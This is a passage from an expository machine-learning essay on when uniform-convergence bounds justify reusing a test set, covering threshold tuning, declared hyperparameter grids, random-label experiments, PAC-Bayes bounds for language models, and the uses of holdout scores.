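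1. Every model that the analyst submits belongs to a class H.
2. The analyst fixed H without any information about the test set.
3. The VC dimension of H is far below n.

Therefore, any amount of adaptive reuse is safe.

A uniform-convergence bound can cover reuse of a test set. If the analyst fixed a hypothesis class H independently of the test set, and H has small VC dimension, then the test set is probably ε-representative for H with a small ε. If it is, and every submission belongs to H, then every score is within ε of the truth, whatever the analyst has learned from earlier scores.

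All three premises are necessary. If submissions could come from outside H, the analyst could fix a list of guessing programs as H and then submit their majority vote. If H could depend on the test set, the analyst could read the test labels and declare a class whose only member is the model that memorises them, which has a VC dimension of zero. If the VC dimension could be large, H could contain every possible function, so the first two premises would hold automatically and the bound would be vacuous.

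"Safe" here means accurate to within ε, which may be too large for the purpose. With n = 10,000 and a VC dimension of 10, a thousandth of the number of examples, the explicit formula still allows an error of 9.5 percentage points. The bound also applies only if the models people submit satisfy its premises, which they clearly do in some forms of reuse.

### Tuning a decision threshold

Suppose the mushroom model gives each photograph a score from 0 to 1 and labels it "poisonous" if the score is at or above a cut-off. Missing a poisonous mushroom is worse than throwing away an edible one, so the developer wants a cut-off below 0.5 and tries several on the test set, choosing each based on the results so far. The developer finished the network that computes the scores before the test set was drawn, and doesn't change it while trying cut-offs.

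Every model that the developer can submit applies a cut-off to one score per photograph. The class therefore has VC dimension 1, even if the network that produces the scores has a billion parameters. With 10,000 test photographs, the explicit formula guarantees that true error exceeds test error by at most 3.9 percentage points, however many cut-offs the developer tries.

An older result does better. In 1933 Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved the first uniform convergence theorem, which concerned the share of a sample that falls at or below a value t. They showed that as the sample grows, this share converges to its true probability for all t at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, which dates from 1956 and got its best constant in 1990, adds a rate. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, describes this history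 and proves a slightly stronger version. Writing F(t) for the true probability and F_S(t) for the share in the sample, the inequality is

P(|F_S(t) − F(t)| > ε for some t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single t fixed in advance, so the bound is no looser for covering every t at once.

To apply the inequality to the error rate, we split the errors into misses (poisonous mushrooms that score below the cut-off) and false alarms (edible ones that score at or above it). Raising the cut-off produces more misses and fewer false alarms, so the total error is not the kind of share the inequality covers, but each part is. For misses, we treat every edible mushroom as if it scored above all possible cut-offs, so the share of photographs below the cut-off equals the share that are misses. False alarms work the same way in the opposite direction.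 If each part's bound may fail with probability 2.5%, each share is accurate to ±1.5 points, and the total error is accurate to ±3.0 points for every cut-off at once. That is a little over twice the width of Hoeffding's interval for one cut-off fixed in advance.

Reeve proves a local form of the inequality, which gives a tighter bound over a restricted range of cut-offs when F(t) stays close to 0 or 1 throughout that range. If the developer decides beforehand to consider only cut-offs so low that true misses never exceed 3% of all photographs, the allowance for underestimating misses falls from 1.5 percentage points to about 0.5.

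A developer who worries about poisoning may care more about the share of poisonous mushrooms that the model misses. That estimate uses only the poisonous test photographs. If there are 1,000 of them, the inequality gives a margin of ±4.3 points, again for all cut-offs. None of these guarantees would hold if the developer retrained the network in response to a test score, because cut-offs on the new network's scores would form a different class.

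### Searching a declared grid

Hyperparameter tuning on a test set can also satisfy the premises. Suppose the developer lists ten possible values for each of six settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. The developer also fixes the training data, the training code and the random seed, which determines every random choice during training. Each of the 10^6 combinations of settings then produces exactly one trained model, and H is the set of these models. The developer makes all these choices without any information about the test set.

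H is well defined even though the developer will probably never train most of its members. Its contents depend on the training data, but the bound requires only that H be independent of the test set. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the bound for this case, where someone evaluates a set of trained models on separately drawn data. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the interval is therefore ±3.0 points, as for any million models fixed in advance.

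The developer can now search the grid in any way, such as trying settings by hand, using a program that predicts promising settings from earlier test scores, or training all million models and keeping the best. With 95% probability, all the test scores are still simultaneously within 3.0 points of the models' true errors, and the model with the best test score is at most 5.9 points worse in true error than the best model in the grid. The tree bound, which does not use the grid, already allows a gap of 3.3 points after two scores.

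The class contains only the models that the grid can produce, not everything the network architecture could represent with other weights. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the finite-class formula for a class of that size is vacuous at n = 10,000. But training from the declared grid can reach only a tiny fraction of these settings, so the rest cannot appear among the submissions. A class of 10^6 models can't shatter 20 data points, since that would take 2^20 models, or about 1.05 million. Its VC dimension is therefore at most 19 for any architecture. For a finite class like this one, it is still better to count the models directly, which gives a bound of 3.0 percentage points, while the explicit VC formula with d = 19 gives 12.

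A developer who expects to need more freedom can declare a larger class, often with only a slightly wider interval. Allowing 1,000 random seeds for each setting makes 10^9 models and widens the interval to ±3.5 points. If the developer also saves each model at 100 stages of training, to pick the best stage by test score, there are 10^11 models and the interval is ±3.8 points. Combining models widens the interval more. A developer who wants the option to submit a majority vote of any five models from the original grid has to declare all such votes. There are fewer than 10^30 of them, which gives an interval of about ±6.0 points.

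## Why the bound does not cover models chosen freely

Tuning a cut-off and searching a declared grid are safe because the developer has ruled out every other model in advance. Most people who work on a benchmark set no such limit. They may collect new training data, change the architecture, borrow a method from a recent paper, combine other people's models or write rules by hand. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, this freedom is part of how benchmarks work. Model builders may do anything with the training set, and the test set is used only to rank the results.

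A uniform-convergence bound requires a hypothesis class H chosen without the test data. If people may submit any model, the only class certain to contain every submission is the class of all models they could submit. The VC dimension of that class, or any similar measure of its complexity, is so large that the bound, though still true, places no limit on the gap between test error and true error.

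The bound limits the worst gap in the class, so a vacuous bound does not show that anyone's score is wrong. The models people submit may all have gaps close to zero, but uniform convergence over this class cannot guarantee that.

### A model that is right on the test set and wrong elsewhere

No bound below 100 percentage points is possible for the class of all functions, because for every test set S, the class contains a function f_S that labels the photographs in S correctly and all others incorrectly.

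If every photograph has one correct label and only a negligible chance of appearing in the data, the largest gap in the class is close to 100 points on every test set. Neither a larger test set nor a larger δ would therefore allow a much smaller bound for the whole class.

A much smaller class of functions causes the same trouble, so the trouble does not depend on including functions that nobody could write down. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can give any n distinct data points any labels, where d is the number of inputs. The network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

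The network takes a weighted sum of each image's pixels, with the d weights chosen so that each image gets a different number. We sort the images by this number and give each one its own unit, which is zero up to a threshold just below that image's number and then rises. Only the first unit is active on the first image, so we can set its output weight to produce the label we want. The second unit is zero on the first image, so we can use its output weight to correct the second image without changing the output on the first, and so on through the list. The network has n thresholds, n output weights and d input weights, for a total of 2n + d parameters.

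For a million images of CIFAR-10's size, with 3,072 pixel values each, 2,003,072 weights are enough to fit any labeling. The previous section's example of a class that shatters a million points therefore applies to these networks. Whichever 10,000 of the images form the test set, some network in the class is right on all of them and wrong on at least 99% of the million. Many networks in everyday use have far more than two million weights.

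### Sixty million parameters and 50,000 images

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an eight-layer network of about 60 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Researchers usually evaluate such networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. At that sample size, the explicit VC formula from the previous section exceeds 100 percentage points once the VC dimension passes about 18,600.

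*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of any ReLU network with W weights and L layers is at most a constant times W·L·log W. It also proves that some architectures have a VC dimension of at least a constant times W·L·log(W/L). With W = 60 million, L = 8, base-2 logarithms and the constant set to 1, the upper bound is about 12 billion.

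The VC dimension could be far below the upper bound of 12 billion, but the lower bound comes from a construction with explicit sizes. The construction stores labels in the binary digits of the weights, much as the sine-wave family stored them in θ. One part of the input selects a weight, another part selects a digit, and the network outputs that digit. A weight with 17 readable digits can hold 17 labels, which is how the VC dimension can exceed the number of weights. Deeper networks can read more digits from each weight. With eight layers and 60 million parameters, about 56 million weights can store 17 labels each, so the VC dimension is at least 950 million, or 19,000 times the number of ImageNet validation images.

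This architecture is artificial. It takes 56 million inputs, while a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels provides 268,203. The lower bound therefore does not give the VC dimension of the 2012 network or of any other network in use, but it does show that nobody can prove a useful limit on VC dimension from the number of weights and layers alone. Hardt and Recht give the rule of thumb that, for many families of models, VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, and the uniform-convergence bound becomes useless once there are more parameters than examples.

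We can avoid VC dimension by counting, as for the declared grid. If each of the 60 million parameters takes 32 bits, the network has 2^1,920,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 1.33 billion, so for n = 50,000 the finite-class formula gives

√(1.33 · 10⁹ / (2 · 50,000)) ≈ 115

This bound of 115 is vacuous, because the two error rates it compares both lie between 0 and 1. Storing each parameter in a single bit would still leave it at about 20. With 32-bit parameters, we would need more than 665 million test images to get the bound below 1, and about 6.7 trillion to get it down to one percentage point. With our 50,000 images, it is vacuous for any network with more than about 4,500 such parameters. *Rip van Winkle's Razor, a Simple New Estimate for Adaptive Data Analysis*, a blog post on test-set reuse, reaches the same conclusion about describing a network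 by listing its parameters.

Hoeffding's interval for a network finished in advance is the same at any size, here ±0.6 points, so the size of the network alone does not cause this. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that capacity belongs to a class of models and not to the individual models in it. A short list of enormous networks is a simple class. The class becomes enormous when the developer may still change the training data, the code and the random seed after seeing test scores, because then the smallest class we can be sure contains the result is the class of all the settings.

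### Networks trained on random labels

A training program may be able to reach only a small part of what its architecture can represent. If that part were simple enough, a uniform-convergence bound over it might still be useful. Zhang and colleagues tested this experimentally in 2016.

They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with one of the ten classes chosen at random. They then trained standard networks without changing the learning rate or any other setting. Since the new labels had nothing to do with the images, the networks could fit them only by memorizing them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four networks trained without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

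| Network | Parameters | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All four memorised the random labels almost perfectly and did no better than guessing on the test images. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images whose pixels the experimenters had shuffled or replaced with noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network trained on more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes reached 95.20% accuracy on the training images and 0.11% on the validation images.

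Explicit regularisation, which developers use to discourage overfitting, did little to stop the networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The small AlexNet was an exception and failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

A VC bound has to hold for every distribution, including one with random labels. On random labels, the small Inception network's true error, estimated on the test images, was 90 points higher than its training error. Unless the sample was extremely unusual, any valid distribution-free bound for the networks this training program can produce must therefore allow a gap of about 90 points with 50,000 examples, and at least as large a gap with a test set of 10,000. The same bound applies when the labels are true, although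 the measured gap was then only 14 points.

We can use Sauer's lemma to make a rough estimate of VC dimension from the experiment. If we sort the ten classes into two groups of five, each random label becomes a fair coin toss. The program fitted the random labelling it received, so it can probably fit at least 5% of all 2^50,000 labellings. If it could fit fewer, its chance of success would have been below 5%. A class that produces 5% of all labellings of 50,000 points must have a VC dimension of at least about 24,800. With 10,000 test examples, the explicit formula is already vacuous at a VC dimension of about 3,700.

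The experiment concerned training sets and did not give the networks the test labels. But it suggests that a developer with those labels could build something close to f_S from a standard architecture by training it on the 10,000 test images with correct labels and 40,000 other images with wrong ones. A network that can fit 50,000 arbitrary labels should fit these too.

Zhang and colleagues presented their findings as a challenge to statistical learning theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues, writing ten years later, agree that the results refute the idea that training can reach only a simple class of models, but they see no contradiction with the theory. A class needs finite capacity only for a guarantee that covers all distributions, so a rich class may still do well on the distributions that occur in practice. Dive into Deep Learning similarly calls these guarantees intellectually valuable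 but of limited practical use in deep learning.

### Votes over a fixed list of models

The examples so far might suggest that a sharper theorem would solve the problem. For some classes it could not, because the possible damage really is about as large as the bound. One of these is the class from the previous section that contains every majority vote over a fixed list of models. With k models on the list it has 2^k members, and its bound is

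√((k · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

which is about 0.59·√(k/n) once k is large. The analyst who keeps the lucky guessing programs and lets them vote submits a member of this class, and the gap of that vote is about 0.23·√(k/n). A valid uniform bound cannot be smaller than a gap that the analyst can reliably produce. A better proof could therefore improve the formula by a factor of 2.6 at most, and could not change its dependence on k and n.

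| Base models (k) | Largest gap for the k models: bound | Largest gap for all votes: bound | Gap the majority vote produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 19 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 59 | 21 |

The numbers are in percentage points, for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The bound for all votes is wide because each extra base model doubles the number of possible votes. The formula requires about 660,000 test photographs to guarantee all votes over 1,000 models to within 2.3 points, the same bound as for the models themselves.

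A finer measure of complexity does help with some votes. Hardt and Recht describe a theorem by Robert Schapire and colleagues that uses the margin of a vote, the share of votes for the correct label minus the share for the wrong one. Choose a margin θ and count every photograph with a margin of θ or less as an error. The true error then exceeds this stricter test error by at most a constant times

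√((d · ln n / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where d is the VC dimension of the base models alone. The number of models that vote does not appear, so a large ensemble can have a useful bound if its members agree by wide margins on most photographs.

When 500 lucky guessers vote, an average of 252 are right, so the typical margin is only 0.8%. If θ is larger than that, the stricter test error is above 50%. If θ is smaller, the extra term is far above 100 percentage points unless the unspecified constant is tiny. The theorem therefore does not certify the misleading vote, but it still requires the analyst to declare the class of base models in advance.

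### Naming the class after the work is done

The number of models scored during a project is the wrong number to put into the finite-class formula, because it leaves out the models people would have built with a different test set. In that case, different guessing programs would have survived, and a different vote would have been among the models scored.

The same mistake is harder to notice when the class has a natural description. Suppose a team tries many kinds of network on the test set, picks the kind that scores best, and then defines H as the models of that kind with a few adjustable settings. H then depends on the test set, so its VC dimension guarantees nothing about the scores, even if it is small. A valid class would also have to include the kinds of network that the team would have chosen if the scores had been different, as the tree of possible choices does.

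The class must be chosen independently of the test data, but it can be written down later if the team can show that it had settled on the kind of network and its settings before it used the test set. The team can also name the class at the end of the project and then collect a new test set. The bound then applies to the new scores, but not to the ones that led to the class.

### Weighting nested classes in advance

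A more careful proposal, which Vladimir Vapnik developed as structural risk minimisation, is to declare many classes at once and let the bound for a model depend on its class. The classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on run from simple to complex, each usually containing the one before. The analyst gives each class a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and the bound for Hᵢ is allowed to fail with probability at most wᵢδ. By the union bound, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, even if there are infinitely many classes.

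Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the version with a finite number of equally weighted classes. For each model, the learning program adds the model's empirical risk to the allowance for the simplest class containing it, then picks the model with the smallest total. The analyst can thus consider complex models without losing the tighter guarantee for simple ones. According to a University of Toronto lecture slide, choosing models by such a bound makes sense only if the bound is fairly tight, "which it usually isn't".

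Splitting δ among classes widens the intervals surprisingly little. With 10,000 test photographs, a grid of a million models has an interval of ±3.0 points if it is the only declared class and ±4.0 points if it gets a millionth of δ. An analyst can therefore declare a great many small classes and choose among them later.

But the weights cannot be large for every model. If the analyst spreads the weight over individual models and gets the bounds by counting, a model needs a weight of at least about 10^−20 to have an interval of ±5 points. Since the weights add up to at most 1, no more than about 10^20 models can have such an interval, which is fewer than the number of possible settings of a network with just three 32-bit parameters.

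The weights must also be fixed before anyone uses the test set, which leaves little weight for methods that nobody has invented yet. Hardt and Recht reproduce the February 1999 leaderboard of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. It listed linear classifiers, nearest-neighbour methods, support vector machines and several small neural networks, with test errors from 12.0% down to 0.7%. Someone could have declared a class for each of these methods then, but not for networks trained with dropout or batch normalisation, which researchers introduced about fifteen years later.

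At best, such networks would have fallen into a catch-all class for large networks of any kind. A high weight would not have helped, because the allowance for a large class comes almost entirely from its size. For the class of all 60-million-parameter networks, the allowance on 50,000 images is about 115 whether the weight is one half or one in a million. A catch-all that gives more weight to models with short descriptions can give a smaller allowance, but only for those models. If the analyst adds a class or raises a weight after seeing which methods score well, the declaration depends on the test data again.

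### Relying on researchers' habits

Researchers use a few families of architectures, start from one another's code and try to make their models work on new data, so it seems unreasonable for the bound to allow for f_S or a vote of random guessers. However, these habits do not define a hypothesis class. The class of neural networks is well defined, but its bound is vacuous.

Hardt and Recht call a sequence of models ζ-similar if, for any two of them, the probability that the model with the lower empirical risk is wrong where the other is right is at most ζ. For example, if two models have error rates of 6% and 8% and their mistakes are independent, the better model is wrong where the other is right on 5.5% of examples. If they mostly get the same hard examples wrong, this share is much smaller. Deep networks tend to be more similar than their error rates alone imply, and this similarity effectively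 shrinks the tree of possible choices.

A stricter rule gives a bound without counting models. Suppose a competition host publishes a reference model g, finished before anyone drew the test set. Every submission must agree with g on at least 98% of the test photographs and at least 98% of new ones. A submission's test error is then at most 2 points below g's, and its true error is at most 2 points above g's. When n = 10,000, g's test error is within 1.4 points of its true error with 95% probability. So, with at least that probability, no submission's true error is more than 5.4 points above its test error, however many models people score and even if they know all the test labels.

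The host can check each submission's agreement with g directly on the test photographs, and can estimate its agreement on new photographs using a fresh, unlabelled batch for each submission. Under this rule, nobody can improve on g by more than 2 percentage points. A new method that cut the error rate from 6% to 3% would break the rule, because it would have to disagree with g on at least 3% of photographs.

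Benchmarks generally have no such rule. Past models have been similar even though entrants were free to submit something else. That similarity may help explain why their scores have held up, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues, but the next entrant could still submit a new architecture or a vote over everyone else's models.

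## What the holdout method is for when theory is missing

A holdout estimate is most valuable for models about which learning theory provides little information. A uniform-convergence bound requires a class of models, and a benchmark that accepts any model has no useful class to put into it. Hoeffding's interval doesn't require a class. It holds for any model finished without the test set, even if the seller keeps the model's design secret.

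Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, says the independence of the examples is the only assumption here that nobody can verify. Langford describes a bound as a game in which a learner tries to convince a sceptic that a model works. With a test set, the learner only has to commit to a model before seeing the test examples. With a bound on training error, the learner usually has to commit, before seeing the training examples, to a weight for every model that training might produce. Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, explains the same advantage by noting that a test set relies only on assumptions about how the data was collected, so it can be used to check any assumption about the model.

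Benchmarks developed from this freedom. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt traces them to common sense and intuition rather than scientific principles.

### A dilemma for bounds on a class

Suppose a developer has a class H that is simple enough for a useful bound on the test set, and chose it before collecting any data. The bound also applies to the training set, which is usually larger. For a class of VC dimension 10, the explicit formula allows a gap of 9.5 percentage points on 10,000 test photographs, but only 4.6 on 50,000 training photographs. The developer could then get a tighter guarantee from the training error without holding out any data. Langford remarks that a very tight bound on the training error would make a test set unnecessary.

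Holding data out can also greatly reduce accuracy. Langford notes that for some learning problems, adding the test examples to the training set would cut the true error from 50% to zero. This can happen when the label indicates whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Each example gives one equation about the subset, and until a developer has enough equations to solve for it exactly, they can do no better than guess.

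If H is too rich to give a useful bound with 50,000 training photographs, it is also too rich to give one with 10,000 test photographs. The bound for H is therefore useful on the test set only when it is also useful on the training set, and in that case the developer could have done without a test set.

This dilemma assumes that the developer fixed H without using either the training data or the test data. A declared grid of a million training runs violates that assumption because its members are trained networks, which depend on the training photographs. For the test set, H has a million members and the interval is ±3.0 points. For the training set, H would have to include every network those runs could produce from any training set, and the random-label experiment suggests that this class is far too rich to give a useful bound. The test-set bound is useful here even though the training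 set has no comparable bound. The same is true when the developer tries cut-offs on the scores of a finished network.

The dilemma also fails when the training and test data come from different sources. Suppose a developer trains a simple classifier on photographs from the web and wants to know how well it does on photographs from foragers. A tight bound on its training error would apply only to the web photographs, so the developer would still need a test set from the foragers.

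The dilemma therefore applies to bounds based on an architecture's complexity, when training and test data come from the same distribution. It does not rule out bounds based on the number of trained candidates. But a developer who uses such a bound still relies on held-out data, and uses the count in place of a theory of why the networks work.

### Trained networks for which uniform convergence fails

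The random-label experiment leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for only the networks that a training program produces on realistic data. If it did, a bound computed from the training set might be useful, and the test set would matter less.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give reasons to doubt this. They first examined published bounds that depend on the size of a network's weights instead of their number. They trained five-layer networks on growing portions of MNIST, stopping when the network got 99% of the training images right by a set margin. When they updated the weights after every image, a tenfold larger training set cut the test error by about 63% but made the bounds almost five times as large, because the weights moved further from their starting values. The bounds scaled better with larger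 batches.

They then constructed a problem in which no uniform-convergence bound can work. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, a few signal coordinates that reveal the label, and a very large number D of noise coordinates. The noise is Gaussian and independent of the label. The model is a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. Training takes one step, which sets each weight to the sum, over the m training examples, of the label times that coordinate.

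On a new example, the signal contributes 4y to the weighted sum. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32·√(m/D), which is 0.32 for 10,000 training examples and 100 million noise coordinates, so the classifier is almost never wrong on new data. On a training example, the weights contain that example's noise, which adds about 32y and brings the sum to about 36y. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set leaves the signal's contribution at 4y but changes the noise's contribution to about −32y, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

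Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed data set S′ is as likely as the original S. A uniform bound may fail on a fraction δ of data sets, but these must be the same data sets for all classifiers. If δ is at most a quarter, the bound holds on both S and S′ for at least half of all data sets S. For some of these, the classifier trained on S is wrong on all of S′, although its true error is close to zero, so the bound can't be much below 100 percentage points.

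The class in this argument contains only classifiers that the training program produces, and all of them have a true error near zero, so removing bad models can't improve the bound. The bound also fails for a reused test set, because for almost any test set of m examples, the class contains a classifier that was trained on the reversed copy and gets every test example wrong.

An ordinary holdout estimate works for this problem. If a finished classifier makes no mistakes on n fresh examples, Langford's test set bound limits its true error to at most ln(1/δ)/n, with confidence 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 0.03%.

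Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. The test error fell as they added training points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which gives a data set with the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every moved point, even when there were 60,000. Its decision boundary was roughly right overall but bulged around each training point.

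Nagarajan and Kolter's result does not contradict the theorem that a class is learnable only if it has the uniform convergence property. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, the theorem concerns learning under every distribution, while their result concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

Nagarajan and Kolter's proof relies on a classifier that does worse on the reversed data than on new data, which is the opposite of overfitting. The proof therefore might not rule out a one-sided bound, which limits only how far the true error can exceed the empirical error, but they know of no easy way to prove one. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

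### Bounds on training error that are not vacuous

If we set all the noise weights in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier to zero, we get a different classifier with very few parameters, for which a useful bound exists. Their theorem shows that this bound cannot be extended to the original classifier. Most of the useful bounds that researchers have found for real networks similarly cover a compressed or randomised version of the network rather than the original.

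The simplest kind, which Langford calls the Occam's Razor bound, spreads weight over individual models, as in the earlier scheme for nested classes, but fixes the weights before anyone sees the N training examples. If model c has weight P(c), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every model exceeds its training error by at most

√((ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

If the analyst fixes a language for describing models, they can give a model with a b-bit description the weight P(c) = 2^−b. Then ln(1/P(c)) is about 0.69b, so a network that compresses to fewer bits has a tighter bound.

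PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to models with continuous parameters, where any single setting would have a weight of zero. The analyst again fixes a distribution P over models in advance. After training, the analyst picks another distribution Q, for instance a cloud of settings around the trained weights, and draws a model from Q for each prediction. The average gap between true and training error under Q is then at most

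√((KL(Q‖P) + ln((N + 1)/δ)) / (2N))

where KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(c)/P(c)) over models drawn from Q, measures how far Q has moved from P. A wide cloud costs less than a narrow one, so the bound favours networks that still work when someone disturbs their weights.

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method to get a non-vacuous bound for a small randomised network on MNIST. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews this and later results, including a 2024 bound by Lotfi and colleagues for the large language model LLaMA2. That bound applies to a version of the model that stores each weight in 2 bits. According to the review, such a guarantee may not hold for the original model.

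Recent papers have gone further with language models. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the features it uses from a fixed dictionary instead of by its parameters. The loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token (a word or part of a word), and a bound is non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. The table gives the results in bits.

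| Model | Sample size | Loss on the sample | Bound on expected loss | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

A model guessing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens would have a loss of 14.84 bits. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the bound rules out very little. On the sample, the model's loss was equivalent to guessing among about 165 equally likely tokens. The larger model has the better bound, whereas a bound based on parameter count would be worse for the larger model.

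*Requential Coding* (2026) found a similar trend with a new compression method. As training data grew in proportion to model size, the method needed fewer bits per parameter and the bound improved. The guarantee covers a student model distilled from a teacher, not a model trained in the usual way. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends compression bounds to language models that learn from automatically checked answers.

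Theoretical bounds are tighter when developers adjust only a small part of a system. Suppose a developer searches for the best 20-token prompt for a finished language model, using a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10^94 such prompts, and the finite-class formula gives ±10.5 points with 10,000 labelled examples. With only 100 examples it gives ±105 points, which is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses this by choosing a P that gives promising prompts more weight.

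*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) computes guarantees without held-out data for language models that grade other models' answers. If such bounds become tight enough, developers can use all their labelled examples for tuning, as the dilemma implies for simple classes.

### How the two kinds of bound compare

We can calculate how simple a model must be for its training error to be as informative as a test set. Suppose we have 60,000 labelled photographs. If we hold out 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality tells us with 95% confidence that a finished model's true error is at most 1.2 points above its test error. If we train on all 60,000 instead, the Occam formula gives the same 1.2-point limit above the training error only if the model can be described in at most 21 bits, which is enough to pick one model out of about two million.

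The comparison is less one-sided for models that make no training errors, because the uncertainty in an error rate shrinks as the rate approaches zero. The Occam bound is then (0.69b + ln(1/δ))/N, which limits the true error to 1.2% for a model with a 1,000-bit description and no errors on 60,000 photographs. A network with a million parameters would need extraordinary compression to fit in 1,000 bits.

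Langford compared the bounds for support vector machines, a kind of classifier popular at the time, on eight real data sets of 145 to 1,428 examples. Holding out 30% of the examples as a test set gave tighter bounds than PAC-Bayes, even when PAC-Bayes used all the data. For decision trees, the Occam bound was sometimes tighter than the test-set bound on the smaller data sets, where holding out a fifth of the examples left a very small test set.

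For language models the difference is much larger. The bound for GPT-2 Small with 200,000 samples is 7.5 bits above the loss on the sample. If the loss on any single prediction is at most 20 bits, Hoeffding's interval for a finished model on 200,000 independent held-out samples is ±0.06 bits. Neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent, so a real test would need more text, but the text would have to be extremely repetitive to widen the interval to 7.5 bits.

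Nagarajan and Kolter want a bound that explains why networks generalise. Besides being small, it should shrink with more training data, vary correctly with the network's width and grow when the labels are corrupted. A test score does not explain any of these patterns. Langford suggests that even a loose bound may change with a setting in a way that helps in choosing its value. In the recent language-model papers, the bounds are wide, but their trend with model size is still informative.

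### Certifying, selecting and ranking

People use a holdout score to certify an error rate, select one of their own models, or rank competing models, and each use places different requirements on the data.

Certification is the most demanding use of a holdout set. A buyer who will accept the mushroom model only if its true error is below 7% needs a valid interval around its test error of 6.2%. Langford recommends calculating this interval exactly from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The common shortcut, two standard deviations either side of the test error, gives an interval of zero width for a model with no test errors. For 38 errors in 100 examples, if the interval is allowed a 10% chance of missing the true error, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of 26% to 50%, and the exact method gives 30% to 47%.

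Selection requires only that good models tend to get better scores than bad ones. If reuse has made every score 3 points too optimistic, the developer still picks the right model, so adaptive overfitting harms selection only when it inflates some models' scores more than others'. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* recommend a separate validation set for selection and warn against choosing models by the gap between training and validation performance. For example, a model with 20% training error and 21% validation error has a smaller gap than one with 1% and 6%, but it makes more than three times as many mistakes on validation data.

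When a developer selects the model with the best validation score, that score tends to be too good, because selection favors models that scored well by chance. The developer can still certify the selected model on a test set that played no part in the selection.

Ranking two models depends on the photographs that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose model A makes 600 errors on 10,000 photographs and model B makes 650. If they share 550 errors, A alone is wrong on 50 photographs and B alone on 100. The standard deviation of A's lead is then about √150, or 12 photographs, so a lead of 50 is very unlikely to be luck. If their errors are unrelated, they share only about 39, the standard deviation is about 34, and a lead of 50 is weak evidence that A is better. The separate confidence intervals for A and B would overlap in both cases.

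Once models become very accurate, a test set may no longer be enough to rank them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or about 13 errors on its 10,000 test digits. A model that makes 10 errors on the same test set could easily be no more accurate on new digits.

A test set can rank models correctly even when the error rates measured on it no longer hold for new data. If new photographs are blurrier and every model's error rate rises by 5 percentage points, the measured rates are too low, but the models' order is unchanged. Hardt argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, rather than accuracy figures, because rankings have tended to persist on other data sets.

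### One fitted model and the method that trained it

A test score estimates the true error of one fitted model. Papers often use it to support a claim about a training method, such as a new optimiser or architecture. The performance of a method A is the average true error of the models it would produce,

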